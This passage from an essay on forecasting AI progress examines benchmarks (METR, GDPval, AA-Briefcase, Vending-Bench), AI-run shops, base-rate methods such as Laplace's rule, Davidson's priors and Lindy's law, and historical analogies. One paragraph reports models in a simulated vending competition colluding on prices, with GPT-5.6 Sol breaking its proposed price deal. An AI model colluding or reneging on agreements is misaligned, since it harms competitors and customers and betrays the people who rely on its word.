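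Part of the divergence may be an artefact, because the failures on easy tasks and the regression error that inflated METR's 50% horizons also lowered its 80% horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 was later close to the 80% trend. So the reply seems roughly right over several years, but it was wrong for most of 2025.

The trend also offers little reassurance to anyone who needs near-certain success. If the curve's slope makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Closing that gap would take about two and a half years at one doubling every four months. METR's 228 tasks are too few to check whether the curve holds at 99%.

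### Professional work on a computer

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to test ordinary professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task requires a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck, and takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's product with a professional's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI's models had improved roughly linearly over time.

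Wiblin reports that by July 2026, graders preferred the human's work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, but these graders were AI models, whereas the original graders were people. OpenAI's own automated grader had agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Despite these similar rates, such a grader could still favour the style of AI writing whenever the choice was hard. Wiblin argues that the models must have improved a lot, because less than a year earlier AI graders preferred the human work. That is reasonable evidence that the models improved, but it doesn't show by how much.

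The published scores don't reveal the pace either, because the scale keeps changing. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval and reports Elo ratings, a chess system in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. In early June 2026, it ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first, at 1890. On 15 June, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the company replaced its single AI judge with three and reset the scale so that human experts score about 1000. The company now anchors the scale to a DeepSeek model at 1600 instead.

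GDPval's tasks are also better specified than most office work. Every prompt contains the full background, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models do worse when some of it is missing. The 220 tasks are public, so developers could train on them. Scores also depend a good deal on presentation. Telling GPT-5 to check its formatting and calculations, among other things, raised its win rate by five percentage points.

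Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a messier test. Experts from companies such as Google and McKinsey built four projects, each several weeks long, with 91 tasks in all. The models must find what they need among nearly 2,000 files, which include exports of 25,000 Slack messages and sometimes contradict each other. Claude Fable 5 led in June 2026 but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. No model scored above 50% on 31 of the 91 tasks. Strong models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the prompt and about 40% of those that needed five or more files.

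Newer models do better. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, Claude Opus 5, from July, has 1653 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5, from September, has 1811. In an ordinary Elo system, that lead means winning about 71% of comparisons. Claude Fable 5.2, which set the record on Epoch's index in November, has 1781, which is below Sonnet 5.5. But Elo only ranks models against each other, so it can't show whether the 3% has become 10% or 50%. The test also leaves out one of the harder parts of a long project, because a model starts each task without its own earlier work and never has to deal with mistakes it made weeks before.

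All-or-nothing marking makes models look worse than partial credit does. On GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra satisfied every criterion on 33.2% of tasks. Each document has about 13 criteria, so if errors were independent, a model that met 92% of the individual criteria would get the same result. The all-or-nothing figure matters more for work like a tax return, where one wrong number makes the whole return wrong, than for a report where a wrong number may be easy to fix.

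The same issue affects *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests whether agents can operate desktop software. Its tasks take an agent more than 250 steps on average, compared with under 30 in the first version, and most require information from at least two applications or services. A person takes a median of about 1.6 hours to complete one of the 108 workflows. Researchers publish both a strict score and one with partial credit, so a comparison over time has to use the same one throughout.

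The software around the model also affects results. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) let its agent type commands directly to the operating system, while most of the official baselines only click and type on the screen. It also used the same model as the agent, the evaluator and the simulated user. OSWorld 2.0 is too new to have much history. Kirgis reports that performance on older computer-use tests roughly doubled in the six months to March 2026, though the agents were still very slow.

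### Running a business

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. A model manages a vending machine for a simulated year and must handle hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Wiblin reports that models start with $500 and that their final balance rose from about $1,000 in mid-2025 to about $10,000 in mid-2026. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000.

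The tenfold gain in a year is a doubling every 110 days, which is in one sense as fast as anything on METR's chart. If models kept improving tenfold a year, they would reach the human estimate in about ten months. If they instead kept gaining $9,000 a year, they would need about six years. Two data points aren't enough to show which forecast is better.

The game is also strange because the best strategy is to talk suppliers into nearly giving their stock away, and some recent models have done worse because their developers trained them to be more ethical. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a different version, in which three models ran competing machines and could email each other. They began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of $11,182.

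Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company leased a shop in San Francisco for $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 and a company credit card. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), quoting SFGate, reports a balance of $60,000 about five months after the opening. Rent alone would account for most of the loss, but SFGate adds that revenue is far below the cost of running the AI.

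Luna, an AI store manager, deals with suppliers and tracks deliveries. One clerk calls it a "decent manager", but also says it's almost as if he runs the store while an AI keeps a checklist. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that it had lost track of the policy it wrote.

A café in Stockholm run by an AI agent, Mona, has done worse. Mona arranged electricity and broadband, hired two baristas and started with $18,000. Wiblin says $2,000 of that remained two months later. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays that Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, and then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven. The staff pointed out that they would probably explode. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*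 (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost as much as the café took in sales, or more.

These are only two businesses, with no matching human-run shop for comparison, and Wiblin notes that most new cafés fail anyway. The staff may also hide some of the agents' mistakes by quietly correcting them. The shops are still useful evidence of how capable AI is, because running them requires the long-term planning that benchmarks tend to leave out. They are much weaker evidence of how fast AI is improving. Wiblin thinks that models have gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure" on messy work as a whole, but a few months of trading can't show how quickly that happened.

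### From more code to more software

Even in programming, gains on individual tasks can produce smaller gains for customers. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

That result is now mainly of historical interest. In a follow-up with later tools, METR estimated that developers from the original group worked 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part or did not submit the tasks on which AI would help most, so the true gain was probably larger.

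Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. A bottleneck could produce this gap. If writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.3 times as fast. The rest includes messier work, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. But firms may also be slow to give this work to AI, so the figures don't show how good the models are at it or how fast they are improving.

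### Whether messy work is catching up

AI is clearly worse at messy work than at clean work, but it is improving at both. It is much harder to tell whether the gap is narrowing, because the tests have no common scale. METR's horizon, measured in hours, and the vending-machine balance, measured in dollars, have both grown about tenfold in a year, but a doubling in one isn't necessarily equivalent to a doubling in the other. Elo points can't be converted into hours or dollars either, so the 158 points on AA-Briefcase can't be compared with those gains. Progress also varies among clean tasks, since Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML even though it is a coding test.

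A study could settle the question by giving models several hundred real jobs of different lengths, each in two versions. The clean version would include a complete brief, the relevant files and an agreed test of success. The messy version would include the client's original message, the whole archive, and colleagues who answer questions and sometimes change their minds. Professionals would do both versions as a baseline, and human experts would grade all the work without knowing who or what had produced it. The researchers would run each frontier model released since 2024 on both versions, with the same budget per task.

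In both versions, a job's length would be the time a professional needs to complete its clean version, so that an hour means the same thing in each. Suppose models first manage one-hour jobs in February 2025 in the clean version and in February 2026 in the messy one, a lag of 12 months. If they first manage four-hour jobs in October 2025 and June 2026, the lag has fallen to eight months and messy work is catching up. If the second lag is instead 16 months, messy work is falling behind. This comparison uses only dates, so the choice of scale cannot reverse the result.

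The study would have to be large. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans more than a factor of four. With independent errors of that size, the ratio between the clean and messy horizons would have to change about fourfold from one model to another before the study could distinguish the change from noise. Pairing the jobs and testing many models would each cancel some of the error, but human grading is slow. GDPval's experts took over an hour for each comparison.

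A smaller version could build on the experiment in which Patwardhan and colleagues ran GDPval tasks with part of the context removed. If OpenAI repeated this with every new model and kept using human graders, the results would at least show whether an incomplete brief lowers performance less over time.

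## How a base rate is computed, and how the class chosen changes it

Forecasters who distrust AI's trend lines, or want to check them, can ask how often similar things have happened before, but they first have to decide what counts as similar. For the couple waiting for their kitchen, the base rate of finishing within ten weeks was 25% among all twelve neighbours. Suppose four of the twelve live in old houses like the couple's and none of those four finished in time, while two hired the couple's builder and both did. The couple's kitchen belongs to all three classes, so the base rate is 25%, 0% or 100%, depending on the class used. A class of old houses renovated by this builder would fit best, but none of the twelve neighbours fits it.

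Any event has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes, and the frequency of an outcome differs among them. John Venn described this in the nineteenth century, and philosophers call it the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But narrowing a class makes its members more similar but also fewer, and the data don't determine where to stop.

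In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the problem affects both theories that define probability as a frequency and versions of their main rivals, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. He thinks we can stop looking for the one true probability of an event, because every probability is relative to some class or condition. But we still have to choose which probability to act on.

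More data helps people who make many predictions. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem of choosing a class when there are many predictions, though they can't solve it for a single case. A bank that scores a million borrowers can check its forecasts against the default rate among the young, the self-employed, and people who are both. Nobody can check a forecast of AGI this way, because AGI will arrive only once.

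### When past cases beat a plan

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed reference class forecasting as a remedy for over-optimistic plans. They advised planners to look at how similar projects had turned out before considering the details of their own. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large construction projects, developed the idea into a budgeting method. Suppose a city's engineers expect a tram line to cost $1 billion, and one in five comparable lines went over budget by more than 60%. A city that will accept a one-in-five risk of an overrun should set aside $1.6 billion, even if its engineers have good reasons to expect to do better.

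Experiments on everyday plans support the method. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes one in which people who had planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. In another experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was when they said they usually finished.

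A base rate suits the students' case because they had written many essays, they had the same habits each time, and the new essay resembled the old ones about as closely as those resembled each other. A forecaster can't compute a base rate for AGI this way, because there are no earlier arrivals of AGI to count.

### Laplace's rule and the year the clock starts

One way to compute a base rate for AGI is to count the years of research that have failed to produce it. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a method for this kind of problem when he estimated the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AGI, his method assumes that each year of research has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start.

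The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of p. The chance of n + k failures averages 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance of k more failures after n have already happened, so

chance of success within k more years = 1 − (n + 1)/(n + k + 1) = k/(n + k + 1)

The field of AI research dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Seventy years without AGI give a chance of 10/81, or 12%, that it arrives in the ten years after 2026. Someone could reasonably argue that the serious attempt began in 2012, when neural networks started to win image-recognition contests. Counting from then leaves only 14 years without AGI, and the chance becomes 10/25, or 40%. Both estimates use the same formula, but the second excludes the 56 years before 2012.

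The rule also gives absurd estimates at the start. Before any research had taken place, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten. The ten-year figure falls to 83% if each trial lasts two years instead of one, and rises to 99% if each lasts a month. After 70 years, the trial length hardly matters (monthly trials raise the 12% by about 0.1 points), but the start date still does.

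### Davidson's priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, keeps Laplace's method but replaces the 50% with a more believable first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of research succeeds. He defines AGI strictly, as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the formula becomes

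chance of success within k more years = k/(N + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Choosing a first-trial probability of 1/300 has the same effect as adding 298 imaginary failed years to Laplace's count. Another setting, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. He prefers 1, the value used here, and halving it makes little difference when the first-trial probability is this low.

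The table applies his formula to the ten years after 2026.

| First-trial probability | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 | Start in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 27% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Moving the start from 1956 to 2012 more than triples the answer with Laplace's 50%, but adds half a percentage point with 1/300. The change is small with 1/300 because neither 14 nor 70 failures would surprise someone who expected the work to take about three centuries.

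Very early start dates look like a bigger problem. People have tried to save themselves work since at least 5000 BC, and counting from then cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2% for every first-trial probability Davidson tries. But this count gives a year of the Bronze Age the same weight as a year of modern research. When he weights the years by population, economic growth or technical progress, the period before 1956 counts as only 139 to 220 trials, and the estimate rises back to between 1% and 7%.

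Most of the disagreement therefore moves to the first-trial probability, which Davidson estimates from four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | Davidson's view of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 (cautious) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Most informative |
| Technologies with a transformative effect on work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
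| Possible future technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the first class, Davidson lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so his cautious estimate is only a 25% chance of success within a century. The class of possible future technologies serves as a check on the method. If scientists are pursuing ten transformative technologies and the formula predicts that several will arrive every decade, the formula is too generous. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, but Davidson doubts that proving one is much like building AGI.

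He calls all four arguments "fairly weak" and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300. The central estimate gives a 4% chance of AGI between the end of 2020 and 2036, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule.

### Years, researchers or compute

Counting trials by calendar year ignores how much research people do each year, so a second version of the model defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done. Davidson's central assumption is that this total grows 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general. A year of AI research then contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 count as about 158 typical years, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. The formula gives 40/(300 + 158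 + 40 − 1), or 8%, twice the calendar-year estimate.

In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. To convert research into compute, Davidson uses an OpenAI finding that the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, fell 44-fold in seven years. Total AI research roughly doubled over that period, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. His central estimate for this version also draws on comparisons with the human brain, some of which start counting trials much later.

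| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

All these figures are chances of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020. Those based on compute are now the most outdated. In Davidson's cautious scenario, the largest training run grows about 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036. At the fivefold yearly growth that Heffernan relays, it would have grown that much in under five years. If we carry the calculation forward from 2026, with the same 1956 start, first-trial probability of 1/300 and exchange rate, the base rate depends heavily on how fast compute grows. The chance of AGI in the next ten years is about 12% if compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and about 4% if growth falls to 1.6-fold,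 roughly the pace that the electricity forecasts would allow.

Davidson's overall estimate is 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He gives each of the three versions a starting weight of 30% and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built. He chooses these weights by intuition, then adjusts them according to how well each version would have predicted the failures so far.

That adjustment eliminates extreme optimism but does little else. If the first-trial probability was 1/2, the chance of 64 straight failures was only 1.5%, while at 1/300 it was 82%. Someone who considered the two equally likely in 1956 should have put less than 2% on 1/2 by 2020. But at 1/1000 the chance was 94%, so the record barely helps in choosing between 1/300 and 1/1000, although 1/300 leads to a forecast nearly three times as high.

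A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the model, denies that research has a clear-cut first trial. Davidson accepts that a series of independent trials is unrealistic, but he defends the model as a way of spreading probability over the total effort AGI might require, and says its results come mainly from the inputs. He also tried a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements. With the chance of success in the first century held fixed, two achievements raised the 4.2% estimate to 5.4%, and 100 raised it to 6.9%. The result is fairly robust to this change, though it assumes that only one achievement might still be missing.

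A more serious limitation is that the model, by design, leaves out how capable AI already is. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made its near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI. That reason is weaker now, but in the calendar version 2026 counts as one more failed year, the same as 1974.

### How long a trend should last

A similar formula exists for trends. Lindy's law, the default that Scott Alexander offers in Astral Codex Ten to sceptics who have no model of AI progress, holds that the longer something like a technology or an idea has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If a trend has lasted t years, then

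chance that it ends within x more years = x/(t + x)

This is Laplace's formula without the 1, and the two give closer results as Laplace's trials get shorter. So if two forecasters both start the clock in 2012, one could give AGI a roughly 40% chance of arriving within ten years, while the other gives AI progress about the same chance of breaking its trend in that time.

Alexander dates the trend from 2019, when by common convention the era of scaling up language models began. The trend was seven years old when he wrote in May 2026, so its chance of ending within two years was 2/9, or 22%. Yet he also says the trend's age should be counted from the last time it changed shape. Epoch places a break at the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024, 20 months before he wrote, and counting from there raises the chance to about 55%.

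| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years, if the median remaining life equals the age | The same, if the mean remaining life equals the age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 years | 3% | 5% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| September 2024 | 1.7 years | 55% | 79% |

The last column shows a further ambiguity. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signs of alien technology might last, states the law in terms of the mean: the expected remaining life is a times the present age. If S(t) is the chance that something survives beyond age t, this means

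∫ₜ^∞ S(s) ds = a·t·S(t)

Differentiating both sides and solving for S shows that S(t) is proportional to t^−(1 + 1/a), a power law known as a Pareto distribution. If a is 1, the chance of ending within x years is 1 − (t/(t + x))², which is 40% for Alexander's seven-year trend. His 22% comes from a distribution with a longer tail, in which the median remaining life equals the age and the mean is infinite. He describes the law both as an average and as a median, and says he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution means in the case of AI.

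### Is now a random moment?

The usual justification for the formula comes from the astrophysicist Richard Gott. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* recounts that Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and assumed that he was seeing it at no special point in its existence. That gave an even chance that he had come during the middle half of its life, in which case it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

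Gott's 95% range for how much longer something will last runs from one thirty-ninth of its present age to 39 times that age. For a seven-year trend in AI, that is between nine weeks and 273 more years, which is compatible with almost anything either side believes.

In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), his follow-up to that account, the physicist Carlton Caves argues that the usual derivations of the rule are flawed and don't justify applying it indiscriminately. Before you learn something's age, knowing that you arrived at a random moment in its life tells you about the fraction that has passed. Once you know the age, the forecast depends on how long such things usually last. The rule would give a woman on her ninetieth birthday an even chance of reaching 180, which we reject because we know how long people live.

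A trend's age predicts a longer future only if its risk of ending falls over time, as *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) explains. New products often follow this pattern because most failures come early. If the risk is constant, age doesn't help predict how much longer a trend will last. If the risk rises, as it does for people, an older trend is closer to its end.

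AI could fit either pattern. Its trend has continued after some methods ran out because researchers found others, which suggests that the risk of it ending is falling. But the growth has also relied on spending that rises severalfold a year, and a trend that uses up the resources it depends on becomes more likely to end as it ages. Choosing between these patterns requires a view about what drives the trend, though the law was supposed to work without one.

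People also may not ask about a trend at random moments. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that many more people think about the arrival of AGI as it approaches. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them will live within one doubling time of its arrival, so a typical person who asks should expect AGI soon. Interest also surges before disappointments, which weakens this argument. Still, "no special time" is a substantive assumption, and changing it can make the forecast arrival much earlier.

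A trend can also end because progress speeds up, as METR's did when reasoning models arrived and the doubling time shortened. The 55% is therefore the chance of any change in the trend, and the formula can't divide it between acceleration and slowdown.

The rule somewhat challenges sceptics who expect growth to stop soon, because it gives only a 13% chance that the trend ends within a year if the trend is dated from 2019. If it is dated from the 2024 break instead, the chance rises to 37%, and a sceptic hardly needs a special explanation for expecting growth to stop.

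### The quarrel over the outside view

Yudkowsky objects to people who cite the outside view to end an argument. One blogger had dismissed self-improving AI by classing it with prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true. The economist Robin Hanson had instead classed it with the rare jumps in the growth rate of the world economy, and so expected another jump. Yudkowsky calls this exchange "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer with a class that supports its own conclusion.

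He accepts the result about the students' essays, but argues that the experiments support using base rates where cases are plentiful and alike, so they don't justify a forecast based on the roughly four growth jumps in history. He also suspects that people often choose their conclusion first and then search for a class that supports it. He would instead reason about causes and make only weak, vague predictions.

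Hanson replied that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and had not tried to halt the debate. He sees outside and inside views as ends of a continuum. Outside views rely on easily observed features, while inside views rely on theoretical concepts and longer chains of inference. He therefore wanted to know how reliable concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" had been when earlier forecasters used them. That seems fair, because people can choose a causal story as selectively as a reference class, and a vague prediction is hard to prove wrong.

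Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, proposes in *Taboo “Outside View”* that forecasters stop using the term “outside view”. The term originally meant reference class forecasting, but he has heard people use it for extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts and distrusting ideas that sound strange. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, yet all of them benefit from the original method's good reputation. By his lists, extending METR's trend line is an outside view, but it becomes an inside view if the forecaster also argues that it is the right line to extend.

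One reviewer of the post replied that the distinction had often improved their judgement, and that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful word. The reviewer thought it would be enough to ask people what they mean. Another reader kept the terms for two styles of reasoning, looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder proposal sensible but stood by his own.

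His practical advice is good even for people who keep the term "outside view". Saying "I used Laplace's rule with a 1956 start" takes hardly longer than saying "on the outside view", and the listener then knows exactly what to dispute.

### Making a base rate harder to bend

A forecaster can limit reference class tennis by writing down several classes and their weights before calculating the answer. Davidson's weights are only intuitions, but he states them, so a reader who trusts only the compute version can replace his 8% with 15%, and one who trusts only calendar years can use 4%. The range is more informative than the average because few people who hold either view would defend the number in between.

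Naming the feature that makes two cases similar also helps, because critics can then test whether that feature matters. Someone who compares AGI to mathematical conjectures might say that both are hard problems that many able people are working on. If the number of people matters, mathematicians should have proved popular conjectures sooner than neglected ones of similar difficulty. If they didn't, the comparison gives no reason to think that AI's growing workforce will bring AGI closer.

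Researchers could test Lindy's law in a similar way. They could take every technology trend that statistical agencies were tracking in 1980, select those that had lasted seven years, and count how many broke within the next two. They would have to define a break in advance and include forgotten trends. This would replace an assumed Pareto distribution with a measured base rate, and it would include the plateaus that are mostly missing from Alexander's examples.

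Even careful forecasters would have to choose the weights by judgement. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to calibrate its methods, so forecasters have little evidence about which classes deserve more weight. Adding classes doesn't help if they all lack the same important feature. The technologies and conjectures in Davidson's classes came overwhelmingly from human researchers. If AI systems take over much of AI research, a larger sample of such cases would make the base rate more precise but no more relevant.

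## Historical comparisons used for AI

Most people who argue about AI from history compare it to one or two past episodes rather than compute a base rate. Pethokoukis (2026), in *How fast is transformative AI approaching?*, describes two camps that have chosen different episodes. Economists at East Coast banks, think tanks and government institutions mostly treat AI as an important general-purpose technology, the next stage of the computer revolution, while many people in San Francisco expect a break in history.

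### Electric motors in factories

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries adopt and that leads to further inventions in each of them. Electricity is the standard example, largely because of the economic historian Paul David. Writing for economists who were puzzled that computers had not raised productivity, David (1990) argued that the history of earlier "general purpose engines" made the delay much less surprising.

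Antoine Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* relays David's figures. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. The motors' share reached 50% around 1920, about forty years after the electrical age began, although the technology had worked well long before then. Conversable Economist's *When technology spreads slowly* (2014) notes that the Paris Exhibition of 1900 lit a whole city at night, yet British and American productivity grew slowly for about two decades after 1890 and took off only in the 1920s.

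The delay came from having to redesign factories. A steam-powered factory had one engine, which turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor changed little. As Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* explains, the gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which required new equipment but let them arrange the machines to suit the flow of materials.

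An S-curve for electric motors that passes 5% in 1899 and 50% in 1920 reaches 95% in 1941. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, contrast a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI with an estimate that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If that share grew along the same curve as electric motors, it would reach half of all working hours in roughly 24 to 38 years.

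Factory owners had to buy motors and rebuild their factories to use electricity, while most office workers already have a computer that can run the latest AI model the day it comes out. David later defended the comparison between electricity and computers, and *Understanding digital technology's evolution* offers further evidence against sceptics who think the two have little in common. But even if the comparison holds, it concerns how quickly people put a technology to use and provides almost no evidence about how fast the technology improves.

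### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) centre their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* on the claim that new AI methods, the applications built on them and their adoption proceed at different speeds. They expect the economic effects to take decades. Narayanan's slides split adoption into two stages, making four in total.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
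|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Trials of how much they help users | Reliability lags behind capability |
| Early adoption | People who make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

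Almost every trend line in the dispute about AI progress belongs in the first row. Narayanan and Kapoor are often counted among those who think AI is slowing down, but they reject this reading. Their essay predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they called it "strange" that interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. They add that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't count against them either.

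Radiology is one of their better examples. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan points out that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, apparently not because radiologists still outperform AI at some identified skill. In other cases, institutions slow the adoption of new technology. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

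Some of their evidence on adoption is becoming outdated. In 2025 they reported that, almost a year after the first reasoning model came out, less than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. By the time they wrote, GPT-5, which switches between models automatically, had already increased that share dramatically. This product change removed much of the barrier at once, which is evidence against treating low usage as a sign of slow human habits.

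Part of the argument concerns capability. Narayanan thinks developers have largely exhausted what models can learn from the internet, so AI must now learn from use, as self-driving cars did over decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies this as a central difference from *AI 2027*, in which superhuman AI emerges in relative isolation in a laboratory. If models need experience from hospitals and law firms to improve at medicine and law, slow adoption will also slow gains in capability. The record since 2024 gives this limited support. Models have improved fastest at programming and mathematics, which they can practise inside the data centre, but they have also improved at messier work.

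*AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual impacts wouldn't show that AI belongs with past technologies. Early effects may be gradual for ordinary reasons, such as cautious managers, and later ones may still be unlike anything before. This objection is sound, but Narayanan and Kapoor partly avoid it by saying that they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, only recommending that people treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. Still, a forecast of "decades" depends on AI resembling those technologies in the relevant way.

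Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, thinks the important question is whether AI will improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

The two teams then looked for disagreements about near-term predictions and, to their surprise, found hardly any. They published their joint conclusions in Asterisk in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both teams agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people. They also agreed that the normal-technology view would have failed if such systems were developed and deployed within ten years. They thought AI might saturate nearly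 all current benchmarks, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029.

GPT-6 Astra saturated ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 on the more generous of its two harnesses, but not on the standard one. The result doesn't help decide between Narayanan and Kapoor and the three *AI 2027* contributors, because both teams had allowed for it. They disagree about how far a benchmark score is from useful work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years, while the *AI 2027* contributors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

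### Growth modes and accelerating growth

Comparisons with the whole of economic history can lead to a far more dramatic forecast. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models estimates of world output over two million years as three periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Date it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
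|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144-fold |

If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

A high value of the parameter a makes the change from one growth mode to the next abrupt, and a value near zero makes it gradual. Hanson's fit gives 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry. He also counts the evolution of animal brains as an earlier mode, with a doubling time of 34 million years. If the next speed-up is as large as one of the last three, the world economy will eventually double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

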